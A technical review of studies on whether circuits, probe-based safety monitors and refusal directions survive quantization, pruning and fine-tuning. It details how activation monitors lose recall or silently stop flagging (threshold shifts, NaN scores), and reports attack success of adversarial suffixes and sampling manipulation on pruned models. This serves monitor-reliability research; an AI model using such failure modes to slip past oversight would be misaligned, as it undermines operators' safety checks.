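In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked model components by importance before and after compression. They mainly studied BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which answer questions about images. They compressed the image encoder and the module that connects it to the language model, using either INT4 rounding or 50% Wanda pruning. For 672 questions about colour or size, they patched activations between an image and an altered version with a different answer. They compared the 25 most and 25 least important components in each compressed model with those in the original.

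| | BLIP, INT4 | BLIP, Wanda | LLaVA, INT4 | LLaVA, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, top 25 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Rank correlation, top 25 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Overlap, bottom 25 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

An overlap of 0.76 between two sets of 25 means they share about 22 components. So both methods mostly preserved which components mattered. INT4 did this slightly better, but Wanda better preserved the components' order.

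Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps circuits intact while quantization creates new pathways. Their evidence for new pathways is mostly the low overlap among the least important components. These components have little effect on the answer, so small errors could easily change which ones rank lowest, and a circuit would not normally include them.

The LLaVA figures may also be inconsistent. According to the method, the components are the attention and MLP outputs of each layer, plus the connecting module. LLaVA's image encoder has 24 layers, which gives about 49 components. If 22 of the top 25 stay in the top 25, at least 21 of the bottom 25 must stay in the bottom 25, but an overlap of 0.12 means only about five did. Ranking individual attention heads would remove the inconsistency, because there would be many more components.

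Elluru and colleagues also trained crosscoders on the original and compressed models together. They report that Wanda keeps more features shared (98% against 64% in BLIP) but rotates them more. However, they set the boundaries of "shared" separately for each compression method, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. In the INT4 version of BLIP, for example, the shared range excludes a feature that is equally strong in both models but includes one that is 19 times stronger in the compressed model.

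In a separate experiment on refusal in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, Elluru and colleagues used patching to identify the connecting module as the most important single component, then pruned different sets of components by half.

| Components pruned | Coherent refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| Connecting module only | 35.8% |
| 30 most important for refusal | 32.5% |
| 30 chosen at random | 32.6% |

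Pruning the components most important for refusal did no more harm than pruning random ones. Patching replaces a component's whole activation, while pruning half its weights may change that activation only modestly. A component can therefore be essential to a behaviour and still work well after compression.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) supports this distinction. It compares nine ways of using circuits to choose which components to protect while quantizing the rest to 3-bit weights. Circuits that scored as more faithful when researchers zeroed everything outside them tended to preserve performance better (a rank correlation of 0.73). When researchers instead swapped in activations from another input, the correlation was only 0.23 and not statistically significant. The suggested reason is that zeroing resembles quantization damage more closely. Nine points are too few to be confident, but they suggest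 that a circuit's faithfulness score on the reference model may predict little about how well protecting that circuit preserves performance after compression.

### How the rest of the network compensates

Components can also be damaged without much change in the output, because other components make up for the loss. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this on the Mary and John task, using six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They identified the retrieval heads, which copy the right name to the output, and the copy-suppression heads, which push against it. After damaging the retrieval heads, they split the result exactly:

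$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the loss in the damaged heads' direct contribution to the score for "Mary" minus "John", and $H$ is the harm, the fall in the final score. The difference between them has three parts. $R$ is the support regained because the suppression heads push back less, $B$ is the change in all other components, and $N$ comes from the model's final normalization step. These are the results when Gupta and colleagues switched off enough retrieval heads to lose about 0.8 points, from an original score of about 4.3:

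| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the damaged heads ($D$) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weaker suppression ($R$) | 0.58 | -0.05 | 0.08 |
| Other components ($B$) | 0.16 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| Normalization ($N$) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harm to the output ($H$) | -0.07 | -0.23 | 0.58 |

The two small models more than compensated for the damage, while the largest compensated for about a third of it. One small model compensated mainly through weaker suppression and the other through its remaining components. A finding about how a small model compensates may therefore not hold for a model two or three times its size, even within the same family.

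Compensation still occurs in the largest model. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 backup heads at their original outputs, the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88.

Rounding the retrieval heads to 4 bits instead of switching them off gave a similar pattern. The share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

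These results show how much of a loss of a given size reaches the output. The total harm also depends on how large a loss compression causes, so they don't establish that compression hurts larger models more, despite the paper's title. In Pythia-2.8B, rounding 170 retrieval heads to 4 bits didn't even produce the intended loss of 0.5. Gupta and colleagues also left the suppression heads and the rest of the network at full precision, whereas a real quantizer would also round the components that compensate for the loss.

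Their pruning results support this. Compensation declined with model size when they chose masks that removed many of the top retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend with random masks, which also removed half of the heads. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that the larger of two Llama models generally tolerated equal or stronger pruning on this task and one other. The two findings are compatible because that method searches for components the task doesn't need, while Gupta and colleagues deliberately damaged components it does need.

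The most relevant result for interpretability comes from Pythia-410M, where ten retrieval heads lost 1.70 points of direct contribution under a deliberately crude 4-bit quantizer, but the output fell by only 0.54. Checking only the output would therefore underestimate the damage to the circuit by a factor of about three.

### Same predictions, different explanations

An explanation of a single prediction identifies the parts of the *input* that mattered, rather than components of the network. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) tested whether such explanations hold after quantization in five convolutional image classifiers, each of which only had to distinguish pizza from steak or bikes from bicycles.

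LIME and Grad-CAM both produce heatmaps of an image. LIME hides random parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. The table gives the average correlation between the heatmaps of the original and quantized classifiers.

| | LIME, INT8 | LIME, INT4 | Grad-CAM, INT8 | Grad-CAM, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
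| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.982 | 0.958 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.878 | 0.715 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.811 | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.670 | 0.593 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, so an operator can't use it to judge whether the old heatmaps still apply. The choice of network mattered more than the number of bits, since DenseNet161 at INT4 did better than EfficientNet-B0 at INT8.

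Some of the low LIME values may reflect a poor method rather than a changed model. Rabbi and colleagues tested the heatmaps by tracking the model's confidence as they removed the highlighted regions first and, separately, as they revealed them first. A good heatmap should produce a large gap between the two confidence curves. The gap was only 0.056 for full-precision MobileNetV2, compared with 0.425 for VGG19, so LIME's heatmaps for MobileNetV2 were barely informative even before quantization. Running LIME twice on the same unquantized model would have shown how much its heatmaps vary between runs.

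The gaps mostly stayed similar after quantization, which Rabbi and colleagues take as evidence that the explanations remain faithful. But they tested each model with its own new heatmaps, so the result shows that a refitted explanation works. To test a frozen one, they would have had to remove the regions highlighted for the *original* model and measure the quantized model's confidence.

They also looked at images that the original model classified correctly and the quantized model got wrong. The average Grad-CAM correlations for these images were negative, from -0.05 to -0.63, and they conclude that the quantized model had switched to different visual evidence. But the negative correlations may simply result from having only two classes. If each heatmap explains its own model's prediction, one shows the evidence for "pizza" and the other the evidence for "steak", and these would tend to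 be opposites even in a single unchanged model.

### When to discard a circuit-level finding

These studies define "the same mechanism" so differently that they could reach different conclusions about the same change. The table shows the results four of the tests would give in two simple cases.

| Test | Every component weakens by a third | A head's role moves to a head one layer later |
|---|---|---|
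| Singh and Sajjad: number of salient neurons | No change | No change |
| Zhou and colleagues: patching by layer and token | Same positions, weaker effects | Almost no change |
| Elluru and colleagues: ranking of components | No change | Ranking changes |
| Gupta and colleagues: direct contributions | Loss in the tracked heads | Loss, offset by other components |

The first column describes how strongly components act, and the second describes which components matter. Zhou and colleagues' patching detects the first kind of change well but not the second, because it replaces everything the model has computed at a token up to that layer. Their finding that the 4-bit model uses the same positions therefore doesn't show that it uses the same heads.

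The boundary between degradation and collapse has limited value as a rule for deciding which findings to keep. Every circuit-level finding about a collapsed model should be discarded, but benchmark scores are enough to detect the collapse without patching, and no operator would deploy such a model. The 2-bit Llama scored 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, and 1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

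By Zhou and colleagues' internal measurements, the 3-bit model is degraded rather than collapsed, like the 4-bit model, but its GSM8K score is only 10%, down from 57% at 16 bits. A circuit for arithmetic might still be recognisable in the 3-bit model, but because the model now fails most problems, the circuit would no longer explain how it solves them.

The boundary also doesn't apply uniformly across the parts of a network. On the facts that 4-bit Llama got wrong, rounding only the query and key matrices (which determine where attention goes) to 2 bits left 49% of answers correct, while rounding only the MLPs to 4 bits left 38%. A circuit that depends mostly on where heads attend could therefore keep working at a lower precision than one that depends on the MLPs. Zhou and colleagues give no numerical cutoff between the two modes and say that neither is tied to a particular number of bits.

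So collapse is enough reason to discard a finding, but keeping one when there is no collapse requires patching the circuit's own components in the served model. If the same heads still have the largest effects, but those effects are weaker, the claim about which heads produce the behavior can stand, and only the effect sizes need to be measured again. If other heads now have the largest effects, the circuit describes only the reference model, even when both models give the same answers.

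## Probes and activation monitors after a model update

Checking a probe on the served model is much easier than checking a circuit. It takes some labelled prompts and one pass through the model, so a researcher can test thousands of combinations, as Duan did in the monitor study (June 2026).

Duan trained linear probes on two 16-bit chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes had four tasks:

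- **Harmfulness:** tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
- **High stakes:** tell high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones on the same topics, in prompts that Duan generated from templates.
- **Privacy:** tell text that contains personal information from text that doesn't.
- **Refusal-compliance:** tell unsafe requests from safe ones that only look unsafe, using a public test set called XSTest.

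Each probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Duan trained probes at six layers between 4 and 24, with five probes per layer, each on a different subsample of the data. Duan then froze the probes and ran them on updated versions of the two models.

Five of the twelve updates were quantization methods: 8-bit and NF4 from the bitsandbytes library, GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on refusals, and on removing personal information from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data. GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells, Duan's term for combinations of model, task, update, layer and subsample.

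### Quantization compared with fine-tuning

Duan set two criteria before the main run. A cell counts as a big drop if the probe's AUC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) falls by at least 0.05, and as a failure if the AUC ends below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and NF4 | 480 | -0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
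| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | -0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | -0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | -0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | -0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | -0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization caused big drops in only 1.9% of its 840 cells. For any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of cells with big drops stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

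The smaller differences are less certain than they look from the number of cells. The 840 quantization cells come from only seven quantized models, and probes trained on overlapping data at the same layer tend to fail together. The merged adapters also fail in almost the same cells as the separate ones (an overlap of 0.98), so their row is not independent confirmation of the LoRA result. The gap between 2% and 43% still holds, but the gap between 0.8% and 3.3% is weak evidence of a real difference.

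Duan also concludes that QLoRA is especially damaging, based on an unfair comparison with LoRA. The QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training data. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, provide a better comparison. They trained XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned both models on refusals with LoRA and with QLoRA, using the same numbers of examples for each method. The table gives the average change in AUC across the same six layers, in points (hundredths).

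| Update | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | -2.3 | -0.3 |
| NF4 | -3.6 | -0.2 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | -9.7 | -8.1 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | -8.0 | -5.1 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | -9.3 | -4.8 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | -9.8 | -5.8 |

QLoRA did more damage than LoRA in two of the four pairs and less in the other two. Fine-tuning again did much more damage than quantization.

For the 3B model, though, Bakker and Louizos report that the losses from quantization were concentrated in one of the six layers. If the other five hadn't changed, that layer would have lost about 22 points under NF4 and 14 under INT8. A monitor reading that layer would have become much less reliable after a change that most engineers consider harmless. The 3B results are new evidence rather than a failed replication, because Duan's smaller model was Gemma-2-2B-it. Bakker and Louizos describe both Qwen models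 as the ones in Duan's experiments, which is incorrect for the 3B model.

*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) tested a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its probes detect attempts to make an assistant reveal information to someone who shouldn't have it, such as a patient's diagnosis to an insurance agent. The probes were more than 90% accurate in all but the earliest layers and 100% accurate in the middle ones, whether the model ran at NF4, 8 bits or 16 bits.

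This is weaker support than it sounds. Das and Fioretto don't say whether they fitted a probe at one precision and tested it at another, so the result may show only that refitting a probe at each precision works. The test was also easy. They built 16,000 examples by pairing 80 prompts with 200 personal profiles, and kept each pair out of the test set if it was in the training set. But the same prompt could apparently appear in both sets with different profiles, in which case a probe could score 100% by recognising the prompts.

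Das and Fioretto's fine-tuning test clearly uses frozen probes, which they trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and applied to the chat version. Probes on several later layers remained highly accurate, but probes on most layers got worse. They recommend retraining the probes after any fine-tuning because it requires few resources.

Duan's explanation for the contrast is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is not. That is plausible but untested. Measuring how far each update moves the activations, and how much of that movement lies along the probe's direction, would help. Quantization might move them as far as fine-tuning does, but mostly in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

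### Which monitors become unreliable

Probes fail much more often on some of the four tasks than on others. The medians here cover all twelve updates, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning alone.

| Task | AUC before | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | -0.089 | 57.1% | 0.46 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | -0.024 | 35.9% | 0.27 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | -0.014 | 21.0% | 0.36 |
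| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | -0.005 | 7.9% | 0.29 |

Privacy probes are clearly the worst affected, with 360 of the 768 big drops. Quantization caused at most 16 of those 360, so at least 82% of the privacy probes had a big drop after fine-tuning.

The other differences are less informative, because AUC can't rise above 1. When a probe separates two classes very well, they can move noticeably closer together with hardly any effect on the AUC. The last column corrects for this. If the scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations, is

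$$D = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On this rough scale, the sevenfold difference between privacy and refusal-compliance shrinks to a factor of 1.6, and harmfulness probes lose the least. Refusal-compliance probes seem stable largely because they start with so much separation to spare. An operator benefits from that, but it doesn't show that the model's representation of unsafe requests stayed put.

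Bakker and Louizos's XSTest probes lost an average of 5 to 10 points after refusal training, while at most 12% of Duan's refusal-compliance probes lost 5 points or more after any fine-tuning. The results may differ because the training data differed, or because an average is more sensitive than a count to a few layers with very large drops. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, it would be unwise to exempt refusal monitors from testing.

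The retrained probes' median recovery of 98%, described earlier, suggests that the signal had mostly drifted rather than disappeared. The signal could still have disappeared in several cells despite the high median, but Duan also found that label-free realignment worked in every cell that needed repair.

Two further checks make it unlikely that the losses are an artifact of the setup. Duan trained the refusal adapter with three random seeds, and the median loss varied by at most 0.024. In a comparison of 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUC, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030.

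### Small AUC losses and the alarm threshold

AUC summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds, but operators choose a single threshold that keeps false alarms rare. At that threshold, a small loss of AUC can mean a large loss of recall, the share of high-stakes prompts that a probe catches. Duan's high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 AUC, but their recall fell by a median of 12 percentage points when Duan allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes prompts.

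The formula above gives nearly the same figure. The table starts with a probe that has an AUC of 0.983 and a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate.

| | AUC | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| Classes move closer, new threshold | 0.969 | 1% | 62% |
| All scores fall by half a standard deviation, old threshold | 0.983 | 0.2% | 56% |
| All scores rise by half a standard deviation, old threshold | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% |

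AUC doesn't change in the last two rows. The third monitor misses almost half of the cases it should catch. The fourth catches more than before, but on a service with a million harmless requests a day, it would raise 34,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

Duan's recall figures probably don't reflect this second problem. To measure recall at a 1% false-positive rate, researchers normally pick a new threshold from the updated model's scores, but an operator who leaves the monitor alone keeps the old one. A shift in the scores would then change both recall and the false-positive rate. None of these studies reports both numbers at the old threshold after quantization.

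Even the small losses from quantization might matter. If the probe in the table lost 0.006 AUC, the median loss for GPTQ and AWQ, its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate would fall from 75% to about 69%. Duan doesn't report recall separately for quantization, so the 69% figure is an estimate.

The direct measurements are also noisy. Each task has at most 1,000 examples, 30% of them held out, so a test set contains about 150 negative examples. A false-positive rate of 1% allows only one false alarm, and the measured recall depends heavily on the one or two highest-scoring negatives. An operator needs thousands of negative examples to check a monitor at this false-positive rate, but these are usually easy to collect.

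### When the numbers change and when the text changes

Activations can differ even between two runs of the same weights, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPU programs often change the order when the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together) changes.

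In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Khatri measured how batch size and floating-point format affect probes. The study ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in FP32 (32 bits), BF16 and FP16 (both 16 bits). It didn't quantize any weights. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, each under one configuration, and tested them under the others.

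Khatri also compared verdicts example by example for the probes at the final layer. Some probes read the last token of the prompt, and others read the 5th, 10th or 20th token the model generated.

| Token that the probe reads | All verdicts that flipped | Flips where both runs generated the same tokens | Flips where the tokens differed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
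| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

As long as both runs had the same text, the probes' verdicts almost never changed. Across all 1,392 tests at the prompt, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. But when two tokens were almost equally likely, rounding sometimes changed which one the model generated, and the texts then diverged. In BF16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the 20th in 25%. In FP32, it altered no tokens and flipped none of 201,960 verdicts.

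Most of these flips don't show up in accuracy because they roughly cancel out. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by 0.31 points, but the share of verdicts that changed was nearly nine times as large. Khatri therefore recommends comparing a monitor's verdicts one by one.

In this experiment the label depends only on the prompt, so whenever two verdicts on the same prompt disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. With a safety monitor that classifies the model's answer, both can be right. If rounding changes the answer from harmful to harmless, the verdict should change too.

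This limits what Duan's results show about quantization. All 840 quantization cells use the last token of the prompt, where both models have read the same text. Rounding weights to 4 bits changes them far more than BF16 does, so a quantized model's answers should diverge from the original's sooner, and a monitor that reads those answers will then be reading different text. Such differences in text could partly explain the larger losses Duan found for probes on responses, since Duan doesn't say whether the original and updated models read the same responses. Running both models on one saved set of responses would isolate the change in the probe's reading.

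Khatri's tests are also fairly undemanding, since sentiment and spam are easy tasks and a batch of 16 is small for a commercial service. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work on harder cases at low false-positive rates.

One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in FP16, failed completely because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold. At three of the four layers tested, every value became "not a number". Any probe score calculated from these values is also "not a number", and most programming languages then treat the comparison "score > threshold" as false. A monitor that doesn't check for invalid values would therefore not flag any requests.

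### Why probes hold when SAE features blur

The probe results seem to contradict the SAE results at 4 bits. Only 12.4% of Gemma-2-2B's features survived INT4 rounding in Duan's SAE study, but 4-bit formats such as NF4 hardly affected the probes in the probe studies. The results do not conflict at 8 bits, where 99.1% of the features survived. None of these studies compares features and probes on the same quantized model, so any explanation must rely on indirect evidence.

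The two studies score damage differently, but that can't account for much of the gap. Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the class averages are 3 apart. If quantization adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the AUC becomes

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2(1+\sigma^2)}}\right).$$

Without noise this is 0.983. Noise with $\sigma$ of about 0.37 would lower it by 0.006, the largest median loss for any of the quantization methods. The scores of both classes together have a standard deviation of 1.8, so the ratio of noise to signal is about 0.2. The median Gemma feature had a ratio of 2 at INT4, so on these assumptions the probe scores are about ten times less noisy.

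The most likely reason is that the quantizers differ, since every method in the probe study limits error more than the SAE study's per-row rounding does. Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require measuring SAE features under NF4 or probes under per-row INT4. The SAE study also probably omitted the BOS token, which could have made its features noisier.

Probes and SAE encoders both add up thousands of coordinates, the encoder once for each feature. A popular explanation for the robustness of probes is that random errors cancel in this sum, and the same cancellation should occur for SAE features.

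A probe might still benefit from pooling many *features*, since harmful and harmless requests probably differ in dozens of ways and a probe can use all of them. If it combined 100 equally strong features with independent noise, each with a noise-to-signal ratio of 2, the ratio for the sum would be $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$. That would cover the whole gap, though real features are neither equally strong nor independent.

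Bakker and Louizos came closest to testing pooling, though they combined layers rather than features. Their probes take as input the angles between an activation and the activations of a fixed set of example prompts. On Qwen2.5-3B under NF4, the probes lost an average of 2.6 AUC points with one layer at a time and 0.3 with all six together. But the six-layer probes started with a higher AUC, 0.993 compared with 0.938. Measured as separation between the classes, the losses are roughly 0.26 standard deviations for one layer and 0.19 for six, so pooling layers helped much less by this measure than by AUC.

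Wide gaps between the classes are another possible explanation, and Khatri offers some evidence for it. Changing the batch size in BF16 flipped 0.14% of the probes' classifications at the prompt but 2.1% of the model's next-token choices. Khatri's explanation is that a probe's two classes are usually far apart, while the most likely tokens are often nearly tied. The study didn't vary the width of the gap, and it compared probes with token choices rather than with SAE features. In the calculation above, the distance between the classes accounts for less than a factor of two, because the noise is small even relative to the spread within a class (0.37 standard deviations).

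Finally, activations in Gemma's SAE jump at thresholds, and a probe's score doesn't. These jumps probably make some difference, but they don't seem to be the main cause, because Pythia's SAE has none and only 14.5% of its features survived INT4, about the same share as in Gemma. Comparing each feature's input before the threshold would show how much the thresholds contribute, but Duan's SAE study reports only the activations after it.

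A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Both of Duan's studies include layer 12 of a Gemma-2-2B model, so the SAE and the probes could be run on the same quantized copies. Comparing results on an NF4 copy and a per-row INT4 copy would isolate the effect of the quantizer. Recording each feature's input as well as its activation would isolate the effect of the thresholds, and restricting the probes to 1, 10 or 100 features would show how much pooling helps.

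## The refusal direction and steering vectors in compressed models

Compression can break steering by moving the direction or by changing how later layers respond to it. Most experiments fit a new vector on each compressed model. Far fewer test reusing the original model's vector, which is what happens when an operator quantizes a model without changing the steering code.

### Refusal after pruning and 8-bit quantization

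Chhabra and Khalili looked for the refusal direction in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They pruned half the weights in some copies, using Wanda or magnitude pruning, and quantized others with LLM.int8() or AWQ. They give a compression rate of 50% for every method, so the quantized models have 8-bit weights. People mostly use AWQ at 4 bits, which these results don't cover.

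They repeated the whole search over layers and token positions for each compressed model, and each time they found a single direction that was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it made the model comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They conclude that one direction still mediates refusal after compression.

The table shows where the search found each direction and how closely the direction matches the original model's. "General" and "refused" are the two kinds of instructions used to calibrate Wanda.

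| | Layer | Token, counted from the end | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, LLM.int8() | 14, unchanged | 1st, unchanged | 0.996 |
| Llama-2, AWQ | 14, unchanged | 1st, unchanged | 0.996 |
| Llama-2, Wanda, general | 14, unchanged | 1st to 5th | 0.539 |
| Llama-2, Wanda, refused | 14 to 12 | 1st to 5th | 0.351 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 14 to 12 | 1st to 5th | 0.337 |
| Llama-3, LLM.int8() | 12, unchanged | 5th, unchanged | 0.990 |
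| Llama-3, AWQ | 12, unchanged | 5th, unchanged | 0.994 |
| Llama-3, Wanda, general | 12, unchanged | 5th, unchanged | 0.902 |
| Llama-3, Wanda, refused | 12 to 13 | Unclear | 0.732 |

(In the last row, the paper gives the original position as the last token, but its other Llama-3 rows give the fifth from the end.)

Quantization never changed the source of the refusal direction (the layer and token position it is taken from), but pruning changed it in four of five models. The cosines for those four probably exaggerate the effect of pruning, because the difference between the harmful and harmless averages varies by layer and token position even within one unchanged model. When the search picks layer 12 in the pruned model and layer 14 in the original, the cosine compares two vectors that would differ even without pruning. The one pruned model whose source did not change also has the highest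 cosine of the five, 0.902.

The search ranks candidates using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, so if two work almost equally well, it could also easily select a different layer and position after pruning. Computing the pruned model's vector at the layer and position selected for the original model would show how far the direction itself had rotated.

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal also needs some qualification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals in Gemma-2-9B-it. Removing one direction built from all 11 still suppressed refusal broadly, so the directions share a large common part. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between refusals that come from safety training and refusals in general contexts, and finds that even five directions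 together miss some of the general refusals. Chhabra and Khalili's prompts are all either harmful requests or ordinary instructions, so compression could have changed how the model declines other things without affecting their results.

### Does a moved direction explain lost safety?

Chhabra and Khalili go further and argue that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the refusal direction. Their evidence is the share of 100 harmful requests that each pruned model answered. They made each request plainly, with an adversarial suffix (text optimised to break refusal), and with manipulated sampling settings. The figures for plain requests and manipulated sampling come from runs without the chat template.

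| | Cosine | Plain | Suffix | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | | 16% | 9% | 27% |
| Wanda, refused | 0.351 | 17% | 13% | 26% |
| Wanda, general | 0.539 | 17% | 24% | 32% |
| Magnitude | 0.337 | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Llama-3, original | | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Wanda, refused | 0.732 | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Wanda, general | 0.902 | 4% | 13% | 12% |

In both families, the Wanda copy whose refusal direction changed more is the safer one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if changes in the direction made models less safe. In the Llama-3 copy calibrated on general instructions, the direction stayed at the same layer and token position and had a cosine of 0.902 with the original, yet this copy is the least safe Llama-3 in the table. The calibration text is a more likely explanation for the difference in safety. Calibrating Wanda on requests that the model refuses protects the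 weights that are active during refusal, regardless of where the search later finds the direction.

Magnitude pruning does fit the argument, because it had the lowest cosine similarity and by far the most successful attacks. But it also did the most general damage. The magnitude-pruned Llama-2 scored 54% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while the Wanda versions scored 64.5% and 68.5%. That damage could have moved the refusal direction and weakened refusal separately.

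The paper reports attack scores only for pruned models, which is its biggest gap. It takes the safety of quantized models from earlier work, so its comparison between quantization and pruning combines experiments that used different models and tests. Running the same 100 requests on the four quantized models would have taken little extra work. Five pruned models are too few to establish a link between a shift in the refusal direction and a loss of safety, and four of the five show the opposite pattern when compared within their family.

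The scoring adds more uncertainty because the researchers count any answer that contains a phrase such as "I am sorry" as a refusal. Varshney used the same kind of scoring on harmless instructions and at first got a refusal rate of 37.5%. Of 24 flagged answers that were inspected, 23 were replies like "I'm sorry, but you haven't provided any passage for me to summarize", which were correct because a loading error had removed the passages. After the error was fixed, the rate was 5%.

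### Restoring refusal with the original direction

Chhabra and Khalili also propose a repair for pruned models, called AIRD (artificially inducing refusal direction). It takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original model and edits two weight matrices in one layer of the pruned model, those that write the attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W.$$

If the old matrix outputs $y$ for some input, the new one outputs $y + \alpha\, r\,(r\cdot y)$. The part of the output along $r$ grows by a factor of $1+\alpha\|r\|^2$, and the rest stays the same. The edit therefore amplifies whatever the layer already outputs along $r$, rather than pushing every prompt towards refusal as adding a steering vector would.

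They set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for the MLP and 0.02 for attention. If the direction had a length of one, this would amplify the signal by only 1% in the MLP and 2% in attention. But their notation uses the unscaled difference between the averages. If that difference had a length of 10, the edit would double the MLP's signal and triple the attention block's.

AIRD reduced successful attacks by up to 41%, but these are relative reductions. For Llama-2 pruned with Wanda on refused requests, plain requests succeeded 10 times in 100, down from 17. On the copy calibrated on general instructions, suffix attacks fell from 24% to about 14%, which is still above the original model's 9%. Magnitude-pruned Llama-2 went from 60% to 48%, a long way from the original 16%. (Some of the Llama-3 reductions can't be right as printed. One successful attack in 100 can't fall by 18.4%, so the columns may be in the wrong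 order.)

Accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 2 points. None of these benchmarks includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they wouldn't show whether the repaired models had started to refuse reasonable requests.

The repair is more interesting as a transfer experiment. It takes a direction from the reference model and applies it unchanged to a pruned model. The pruned model's own direction supposedly has a cosine of only 0.34 to 0.54 with the reference direction, yet the repair still strengthens refusal. This suggests that the later layers still respond to the old direction, and that the cosines are low mostly because the search chose a different layer and token. A random direction and the pruned model's own direction would have been useful controls, because editing any matrix in a damaged model might change a few answers out of 100.

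### The refusal direction at 4 bits

Varshney argues that the cosine of 0.996 for 8-bit Llama-2, which looks like strong evidence of preservation, can't be interpreted without knowing how many prompts were used to compute it. Varshney describes that number as unreported, but Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 prompts per class, so we can do the calculation that Varshney recommends.

The split-half formula also depends on the separation between the classes, which Varshney measured only in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-2's activations have 4,096 entries and Qwen's have 1,536, so the expected cosine for Llama-2 depends on how the separation scales with the number of entries. It is 0.967 if the total separation is the same in both models and 0.987 if the separation per entry is the same. The measured cosine of 0.996 is above both, so there is no sign that 8-bit quantization turned the direction by more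 than the usual sampling error.

The result was different at 4 bits. Varshney extracted the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 16 bits and from simulated INT8 and INT4 copies, using 89 prompts per class.

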